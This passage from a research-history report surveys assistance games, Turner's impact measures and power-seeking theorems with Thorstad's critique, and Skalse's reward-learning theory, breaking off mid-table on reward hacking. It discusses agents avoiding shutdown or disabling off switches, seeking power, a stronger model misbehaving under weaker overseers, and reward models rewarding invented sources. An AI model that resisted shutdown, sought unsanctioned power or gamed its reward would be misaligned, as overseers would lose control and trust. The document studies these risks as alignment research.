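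So Belrose's claim about general opinion rested on two people, one of whom rejected it. The substantive disagreement is narrower than it looks. If "irrelevant" means that neural networks cannot learn to play assistance games, the claim was doubtful in 2023 and is now false. If it means that companies built successful assistants without needing the theory, Shah largely agreed. An assistant is also an obvious product, so the theory deserves only limited credit for predicting one.

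### AssistanceZero

The practical objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve one of realistic size. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with hidden information, but such problems are still very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and removed the need to assume a rational human. But games in the literature still had fewer than 20 possible goals.

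*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICML, used a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. It takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house to be built. Both the human and the assistant can move around a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions and place or break blocks. Each change that brings the building closer to the blueprint earns 1 point, and each change in the wrong direction loses 1.

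The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which produced assistants that built between 0% and 7% of the house. Early in training, most of an assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best PPO version received points only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous because it might give an assistant a reason to keep the human from building.

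Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo. It works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in everything both players have done so far. It suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward. It also predicts which block belongs at each position in the finished house and what the human will do next.
2. The program simulates possible continuations. In each one it picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and calculates the average reward over the houses that the network considers possible.
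3. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates the reward still to come, and the program uses this to update its estimates for the earlier moves.
4. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.
5. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the true blueprint and the human's actual moves.

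PPO had to use a noisy score to learn what the house looked like and which actions to take at the same time. AssistanceZero learns to predict the house separately and uses that prediction to plan.

Training took far more games than people could play, so the team needed simulated humans. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight ways of modelling them. Models that only maximised reward, including one that approximated the noisy rationality used in IRL, predicted people's actions badly, built much faster than real players, and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recorded players with planning. This is evidence against using noisy rationality to model long sequences of actions, though perhaps not against using it to model a rater who only has to choose between two answers.

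The team then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of LLM training. One learned to predict human building moves, as an LLM learns to predict text. Another received further training to imitate an expert helper. Each played 1,000 games with the best simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
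|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts human moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study that followed, sixteen people each practised building a house, then built it four more times. They built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. On average, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human player at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it had built the walls a block too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

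Laidlaw and colleagues presented assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not test an assistant trained with RLHF. They argued that human raters could hardly judge single moves, such as a step to the left, and that imitation alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models. Their study is evidence against the objection that large assistance games are unsolvable, but it does not show that the games would produce better chatbots.

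Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant who play repeatedly while the human's preferences change, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They found efficient learning methods whose average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn, and proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. The 63% guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too, which real users would not do.

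### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how to train an LLM this way. The players' actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One LLM would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. In RLHF, raters usually judge one reply at a time, which gives a model little reason to ask what the user means. Raters can also reward a reply that only looks successful. In the proposed game, a clarifying question could help the assistant complete the task several messages later, and the assistant could not succeed just by misleading the user, because the judge would have the real task description.

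The older games did not suit conversation well because CIRL assumes that the human has one fixed goal from a list known in advance. Someone shopping for cake ingredients may decide halfway through on a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remember that it must contain no dairy. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, a paper from Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, stated that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern LLM agents. They replaced the fixed goal with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language, using an LLM to propose goals, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest. In shopping, household and coding tasks, their program matched users' intentions better than assistants that kept no such set, although the users were mostly simulated and the method is not guaranteed to find the best action.

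*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) used an assistance game to decide when an LLM should ask a question. An LLM lists things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much the answer would improve the result. The assistant asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time. This reasoning is close to that of the off-switch game, where the human's decision raised the expected value from 2 to 6, so the robot should have been willing to give up as much as 4 to get that decision.

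Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden ones. An LLM specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the system asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to reason, so better reasoning alone did not produce the system's behaviour. But the models tested were small and cheap, and the system looks only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real users as an important next step.

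These two projects apply the formal framework to LLMs, so by this report's standard it has carried over. However, they do not replace RLHF, because both add a procedure to an LLM that its developer has already trained. The research community is also small. The *Assistance games, assistive agents* section of Shallow Review, an overview of alignment research, lists five recent papers. Russell or Dragan co-wrote four of them, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who work in Singapore and Oxford, wrote the other.

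Other researchers approach the same problem differently. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training an LLM to ask about hidden details of a request. One version practised with simulated users who might run out of patience at any time. The researchers expected this to teach it to ask the most valuable questions first. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which Dragan co-wrote, describes an assistant that does not try to infer the user's goal. It fills in predictable text, such as routine code, and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

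## Impact measures and power-seeking: Alex Turner

Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University from 2016 to 2022, looked for a way to limit the damage an AI system could do if nobody managed to give it the right goal. This led him to try to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to gain power. His proofs inspired several follow-up theorems, and philosophers still argue over the proofs. But in 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released, Turner concluded that he should have left both topics much earlier.

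### A change of adviser

Turner's first adviser, Alan Fern, supported him through a rocky first year, but Turner had to find someone else to work on AI safety. In 2018 he wanted to take an internship at CHAI, Shah's research centre at Berkeley, and decided he would rather risk expulsion than miss it. That decision gave him the courage to look for a new adviser despite the risk to his funding, and Prasad Tadepalli took him on. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) thanks Tadepalli for letting him follow his own ideas before it was clear that they made sense. Several outside organisations, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, helped pay for the work, and grants like these make a student less dependent on an adviser's money.

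### Attainable utility preservation

Some earlier impact measures penalised every change from how things had been, so they treated a crate that a robot had moved across the floor much like one it had wedged permanently in a corner. Turner proposed measuring impact by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that remains able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also remain able to pursue the right one, once its designers work out what that is.

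Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, named this method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer chooses N auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. In its simplest form, the method trains the agent on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

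where R is the reward for the task, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The 2019 version divides the sum by the total value available after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action. The short route is worth 1 and a detour is worth 0.9. The designer has picked three auxiliary goals with the following attainable values.

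| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Go through the vase | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shelf | 0.80 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Robot at the window | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shards on the floor | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Average change from doing nothing | – | 0.31 | 0.02 |

With λ = 1, the short route scores 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 and the detour 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88, so the robot goes round the vase, even though nobody told it that vases matter. If λ is below about 0.35, the penalty is too weak and the robot breaks the vase. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so even the goal of having shards on the floor counts against breaking the vase.

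Turner and his co-authors penalized gains in an agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, hiding from them would leave it more able to pursue those goals than doing nothing would.

AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. If it compared the world with its starting state instead, the agent would incur a penalty even for the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted might lead it to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to cancel the change.

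Filan raised a drawback of this with Turner on AXRP in 2021, and Turner had no clean solution. In Filan's example, taken from a paper by Victoria Krakovna, a robot opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the penalty discourages the robot from saving it.

In a later chapter of his thesis, Turner restates the problem as an assistance game in which the AI has to act before the human has told it the goal. The AI therefore does best by keeping a range of plausible goals achievable. In 2023, Turner called the assistance game framework mostly irrelevant.

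### From small grids to SafeLife

The team first tested AUP in five small grid worlds, with randomly generated auxiliary goals. In one grid, the agent could reach its target quickly by pushing a crate permanently into a corner, or take a slightly longer path that avoided this. As few as five random goals were enough to make it take the longer path. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the run and removed any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals.

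The version that learned by trial and error failed a test in which it should have left its off switch alone. The penalty compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step. Because an agent that waited could still disable the switch on the next step, disabling it at once seemed to change little. Turner and colleagues suggested comparing longer simulated futures instead.

These grids had only dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife, a test suite with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, but it can also destroy green cells, which its reward function ignores. The team measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been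 without the agent.

Random reward functions over so many states would have been too hard to learn, so the team used a single auxiliary goal and trained the agent as follows:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program recorded what it saw.
2. A neural network learned to compress each view into a single number, and that number became the auxiliary reward.
3. For a million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation.
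4. The agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing that amount. The team gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

The auxiliary goal had no intended meaning. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty.

| Task | Reward, relative to no penalty | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
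| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

A simple penalty for every changed cell often prevented more damage on the three tasks without random new cells, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. Using a random formula as the auxiliary goal, instead of a learned one, worked well only on the task with random new cells.

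Surprisingly, one meaningless goal could protect the green cells. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve, so the damage will affect almost any one of them. But they could not fully explain their results. In the small grids, more auxiliary goals had led to fewer side effects, but the results for four and eight goals in SafeLife did not fit that pattern. In the main comparison, the team tested the agents on the same eight environments they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of environments, though they stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. When the team raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

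### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In 2019 Turner could not explain formally why protecting random goals should protect the right one. On AXRP he said he wrote his next paper to find out what in the structure of the world makes this work.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), including Shah, used mathematics to try to settle part of an argument about an older idea called instrumental convergence. The idea is that some intermediate steps, such as staying alive or acquiring money, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all take them. In Marvin Minsky's example, an AI told to prove a mathematical conjecture might turn the whole planet into computers to improve its chances. Sceptics replied that people were projecting human ambition onto machines.

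They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and discount factor γ,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, V*(s) is the maximum discounted reward an agent could collect under R starting from state s, and E is the average over the distribution. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

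Suppose an agent can go left, to a single final outcome A, or right, to a junction where it can choose between final outcomes B, C and D. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and only the final outcome matters. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the best lies to the right with probability 3/4. If the agent goes left, its expected reward is 1/2. If it goes right, it can take the best of three draws, so its expected reward is 3/4, because the best of n such draws averages n / (n + 1). These expected rewards are also the POWER of A and the junction, respectively.

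The result does not depend on uniform rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 orders. The largest reward falls on A in 6 of those orders and on an outcome to the right in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose the right offers a counterpart to every outcome on the left, plus others. Then, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, going right is optimal under more arrangements of the rewards than going left is. Shutdown in these models is usually a single outcome, like A, that the agent cannot leave, while an agent that keeps running can reach many others. Most reward functions therefore have optimal policies that avoid shutdown.

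An action with more POWER is not always more likely to be the best one. Suppose going right leads to a choice of three outcomes, and going straight leads more quickly to a choice of two of them. Going right has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the best move only when the outcome that going straight can't reach is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time.

The theorem covers optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. A trained network may behave far less than optimally, and it may pursue something other than reward outside its training environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjectured but did not prove that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also pointed out that designers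 try to choose good reward functions, so a count of all possible reward functions does not predict how an actual system will behave.

### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The condition can apply to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

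At the fork, any arrangement of rewards that sends an optimal agent left will send it right if A's reward is swapped with B's, C's or D's. By the theorem, if n such swaps always work and never produce the same arrangement twice, at least n times as many arrangements lead right as left. The agent does not have to choose well. One that picks a final outcome at random also tends to go right. But the theorem does not apply to an agent that goes left however the rewards are arranged.

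Turner and Tadepalli connected this with training using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from the rooms of a temple. DQN, an early deep RL algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it go elsewhere. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. The trained agent can stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than the sword, but it leaves to fetch the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli expected better training methods to be more retargetable in general, because a method that can teach an agent many tasks can direct it towards many outcomes.

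They explicitly labelled extending the result to real AI systems as speculation. The extension assumes that training gives a capable agent internal goals, and that different reward functions lead to different goals. If both assumptions are true, most reward functions would eventually produce agents that seek power.

The assumption that agents behave optimally is almost certainly false. The assumptions that replace it concern how training works, and researchers can investigate them. But the theorem still counts every setting equally, while developers use only a few, chosen with some care.

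### Turner's verdict

Turner had doubts about impact measures well before he finished his doctorate. In the 2021 AXRP interview he compared a perfect impact measure to a knob that sets how much an AI may change the world. Competing companies would each be tempted to turn it up a little, and he expected someone to turn it too far. The method also did not address the risk that an AI learns a different goal from the one its designers specified. And he had come to think that maximising an objective was the wrong model for a safe AI, partly because he thought very few objectives would lead a powerful maximiser to an acceptable outcome.

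In his thesis, completed in May 2022, Turner estimated about a 70% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. Soon afterwards he published an account of his mistakes. He called AUP "pointless" for aligning AGI and wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. When he later announced the retargetability paper, he described optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. He thought the original power-seeking paper had strongly encouraged readers to assume that a trained agent pursues its reward.

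Turner gave mostly psychological reasons for staying so long. He preferred problems with clear boundaries and enjoyed proving new theorems, whether or not they mattered for alignment. When Filan advised him in 2019 to write out a complete picture of the alignment problem, Turner felt unready and went back to reading papers. He worried about losing arguments and wanted his posts to be safe from criticism. He also deferred to high-status people in the field, and studied areas of mathematics partly because he felt he had to catch up with them.

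Turner changed his mind after working with Quintin Pope on how people form their values, and his account of the change does not involve language models. He gave this new approach about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution to alignment. He then noticed that he had lost hope in AUP and several other proposals, although the new approach had not given him specific objections to them. He suspected that he had clung to the old ideas until he had another reason for optimism. The 2022 verdict is therefore weaker evidence against AUP than it sounds. The objections from 2021 are stronger because they concern how the method would work and how companies would use it.

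Turner remained proud of much of the work. Instrumental convergence had mystified him in 2019 but no longer did. He had learned to write academic papers, two of which the machine learning conference NeurIPS selected as spotlights, and he still admired the SafeLife result with a single random goal. He thought the retargetability paper had a real chance of applying to realistic training. One reader of his retrospective, who had often sent the power-seeking paper to reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, replied that a formal NeurIPS paper persuaded them better than the older essays did. The reader also thought others might still build on the formal theory to design systems without power-seeking incentives. Turner went on to a postdoctoral position at CHAI, and by September 2024 he felt less pessimistic about the technical side of alignment.

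### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support the conclusion many people draw from them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) explains that money would help with many goals, but that concern for other people's welfare, fairness and the law would rule out robbing a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. Similarly, power may be useful to an AI that would not do whatever it takes to get it. But the argument for catastrophe requires many AI systems to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

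Thorstad also objected that almost nothing in the theorems concerns the people who design AI systems. If most possible reward functions are dangerous, designers should choose carefully, but this doesn't show that they will fail. The theorems also use simple models of agents that are supposedly clever enough to defeat humanity but cannot respond to moral reasons against doing so.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) focuses on three objections to the original theorem. One is that avoiding shutdown differs from seeking to disempower people, and is catastrophic only if the agent already has a goal that would disempower them. An agent that wants to save the whales also has more POWER when it keeps its options open.

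Another objection supposes that designers replace the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 30 final outcomes and the rest of the world has 3, the best outcome lies in Dreamland for 30 out of every 33 arrangements of rewards. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there, and the danger would have an easy fix. But if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, then counting outcomes does not predict what agents do.

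The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on other arrangements of those values. Thorstad strongly prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. He could also commit blackmail or murder, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but this does not mean that he only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. A superintelligent system with a reasonable moral education might be no more likely than he was to end up with rearranged values.

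The retargetability paper offers a partial answer to Dreamland. In the example with the key and the sword, rewards depend on which items the agent holds, and the swap exchanges the values of those items. Thousands of extra screens on which the player holds nothing would not attract such an agent. But this answer requires an assumption about which features of the world an AI's goals will depend on. Thorstad's broader point is that nobody can derive dangerous behaviour without substantial assumptions of this kind.

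On values, Turner's defenders can reply that the theorem shifts the burden of proof. If most goals favour avoiding shutdown, developers need a reason to expect that a particular system will accept it. Thorstad's reason is that capable systems learn morality from training. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could state the objection, but not how it would act with real power. Turner's thesis had already distinguished between an AI that knows what people want and one that acts on it. The dispute is therefore about how training shapes a system's motives, which the theorems do not address.

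### The same questions for LLM agents

Side effects remain a problem for LLM agents, which can run commands and use other software, and may be able to use accounts or passwords that nobody meant them to have. These are new cases of the problems Turner studied, and part of his method has carried over to them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) kept AUP's comparison with a cautious default action but replaced the attainable values of auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty increases after a harmful action and decreases after safe ones. In tests where a stronger model tried to misbehave on software tasks, weaker overseers kept its rate of violations close to a chosen level. The method needs a default action that is actually safe, and someone or something has to recognise harm when it occurs.

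The power-seeking theorems are less useful here. They give a reason to check whether an agent takes access nobody gave it, but they cannot predict how often a particular LLM will do so.

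## The theory of reward learning: Joar Skalse

Turner moved away from theorems about reward functions in 2022, but Joar Skalse, a doctoral student at Oxford, kept proving them for two years after ChatGPT arrived. He studied reward learning, including inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and the reward models in RLHF. He wanted to know when such methods produce a reward function that is safe to pursue.

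Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), draws on five papers, four of which appeared at conferences in 2023 and 2024. One won an outstanding-paper award at AAAI, a large AI conference. None of the five is about language models. Skalse did not change the doctorate's direction, but wrote about LLMs on the side, for example in a 2023 post on using them to generate interpretable code. In the acknowledgements, Skalse thanks his supervisor, Alessandro Abate, for support during an illness in 2021, and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, for funding.

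### Why he stayed with theory

When Skalse explained his research, people sometimes asked, "Isn't that outdated, compared to LLMs?" He answered in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a post from February 2025, when his doctorate was nearly finished. Developers can steer an AI system with examples, prompts or rewards, and Skalse argued that only rewards can take it beyond what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players may become slightly better than any of them by combining their best moves. But it can only outclass them with new strategies if it searches for winning moves, which means optimising a reward. Skalse accepted that LLMs then mainly automated familiar tasks, and expected rewards to matter more once developers wanted systems to do more than familiar tasks.

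The growing use of reinforcement learning on LLMs supports this forecast. However, theory about inferring rewards from people is of little use when a program checks the answers, as in mathematics. Theory about optimising an imperfect reward still applies, because an automatic check can also fail to capture what the designer wanted.

Skalse also thought that experiments alone could not show that a very powerful system was safe. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual tests of a learned reward function fall short. A developer can test the function on new examples, but an agent trained on it may change its behaviour and reach situations unlike those examples. The developer can instead train an agent and watch what it does, but this takes a lot of resources, and if the agent behaves badly, the developer cannot easily tell whether the reward or the training was at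 fault. Skalse wanted numerical guarantees based on assumptions that others could inspect. He thought interpretability might eventually provide them but was progressing too slowly.

Skalse later helped turn part of this argument into theorems in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). The problem, also covered in a chapter of the Amsterdam doctoral thesis *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*, is that a reward model with low error on its training data can still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose one answer in 1,000 in the training data cites invented sources, and the reward model badly overrates such answers. Its average error is small because these answers are rare, but an LLM that learns to score highly may invent sources all the time.

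### What the data cannot settle

Two different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. The best-known example is *potential shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor from the start of this report, the robot begins on square 1, with a cup worth 1 on square 0 and a cup worth 2 on square 4. Suppose γ = 0.9, square 3 has a potential of 10, and every other square has a potential of 0.

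| Step | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 (near cup) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 to 4 (far cup) | 2 | −8 |

Under the new rewards, going right is still worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.81 × 8 = 1.62 and going left is still worth 1, even though square 3 now looks very desirable and the far cup very undesirable. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(start), so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

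In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfectly rational agent | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Behaviour of a noisily rational agent | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
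| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of runs | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

The noise in the comparisons is useful for inferring how much better one answer is than another. If nine raters in ten prefer one answer, the gap in reward must be larger than if six in ten do. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal only which answer was better. But inferring the gap depends on the raters' mistakes following the assumed formula exactly, and real raters' mistakes do not.

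Most of these ambiguities do no harm if the agent stays in the environment where it learned the reward, but they can matter a great deal elsewhere. Suppose a button turns on a green or a red light with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either light has the same average as a reward of 100 for green and −98 for red, so a noisily rational person would press the button equally often under both. If the agent then moves to a building where the button always turns on the red light, pressing it gives a reward of 1 under one reward function and −98 under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new environment works differently, data on people's choices in the old one may place no limit on the average reward of an action.

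The proofs assume finitely many states. An LLM satisfies this in principle, because there are only finitely many texts below a given length. While it writes a single answer, each action also has only one possible result, which is the text with a word added. The button problem therefore doesn't arise there, but it can return when an LLM agent runs commands or waits for a user's reply. In ordinary RLHF, raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the data also leave open what constant is added to the rewards of all answers to that prompt. The constant doesn't affect which answer is best.

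### STARC, a distance between reward functions

Researchers cannot say how wrong an inferred reward function is without a way to measure its distance from the true one. Subtracting one list of rewards from the other does not work. The two columns for the corridor differ by as much as 10 on a single step, yet they rank all policies in the same order. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same outcome are close, but they lead to opposite behaviour.

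Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of measures called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. They calculate the distance in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard version. Reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes, share the same standard version.
2. Divide each standard version by its overall size, so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
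3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also limits the damage from optimising the wrong one. Suppose training replaces one policy with another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The loss in true reward is then at most

U × (best possible true reward − worst possible true reward) × distance

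where U is a constant that depends on the environment. If the true reward can range from 0 to 100, U is 2 and the distance is 0.05, the loss cannot exceed 10. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower limit of the same form, with a smaller constant. For any distance above 0, some change that looks acceptable under the learned reward causes at least that much loss. Any other measure with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

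The team compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a standard version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, STARC ordered five reward functions correctly. But it estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent functions, compared with 1.71 between two exact opposites. Skalse and colleagues suspected that sampling errors add up instead of cancelling out.

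A developer could use STARC to compare two reward models for an LLM, although the distance between them would probably be harder to estimate than for a robot arm. Measuring how far either one is from what people want would require a true reward function, which nobody has. The guarantee may also be too loose to help. In the example above, if U were 20 instead of 2, the permitted loss would be 100, the whole range.

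### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Much of Skalse's work asked whether a mostly accurate model of how people choose gives a mostly accurate estimate of what they want. He studied this in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) partly because ordinary behaviour provides far more data than ratings do, and partly because some plans for safe AI, particularly assistance games, rely on IRL. He also chose the problem because it was hard, and he hoped that working on it would force progress on the rest of the theory.

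Some errors in the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong value of β, which describes how reliably a person chooses well, does not matter as long as it is positive. As with the two cafés, the error changes the estimated strength of a preference but not its direction.

The discount factor is different, because a mistake about it can change what the robot does. Both columns of rewards for the corridor explain why someone with γ = 0.9 would walk to the far cup. A robot that plans with γ = 0.5 goes to the near cup under the old rewards, but under the new ones it shuttles between squares 2 and 3 forever, because it gains 9 on one step and loses 10 on the next, which it discounts to a loss of 5. A smaller mistake can have the same effect if the potential is larger. With a potential of 1,000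 on square 3, the robot would shuttle even at γ = 0.89.

Skalse and Abate proved that with any error in the discount factor, however small, an observer cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the inferred reward function and the true one. At that distance, the two are almost unrelated. The same applies to errors about how actions change the world.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. Someone who very slightly prefers tea and someone who very slightly prefers coffee will both choose almost at random, so an observer may easily confuse them even though their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate found that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including noisy rationality, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be any closer to the true one than the maximum distance.

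These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, including ones with enormous potentials that probably describe nobody. In Shah's simulations, where the rewards were much simpler, a wrong model of the demonstrator usually meant losing only part of the available reward, though it occasionally ruined the estimate. The theorems imply that a guarantee requires further assumptions about what people are likely to want. Skalse began to study such assumptions in the thesis, for example that the true reward function is probably simple, but called the results somewhat preliminary.

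RLHF avoids part of the problem because a rater who judges a complete answer does not have to plan ahead. But RLHF still needs a model of how raters make mistakes. Skalse expected a simple form of RLHF, in a deterministic setting, to tolerate errors in that model only if they were in the value of β. He had studied RLHF much less than IRL, though, and in 2025 he listed the robustness of RLHF as an open problem.

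### When a proxy can be hacked

A proxy is a reward function that stands in for the one the designer really wants. Reward hacking means, roughly, that an agent does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Krueger was one of the two lead authors. If J₁(π) is the true reward that a policy π can expect and J₂(π) is its proxy reward, the pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

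J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

With an unhackable proxy, no improvement in the proxy reward can ever lower the true reward.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a separate reward for each.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
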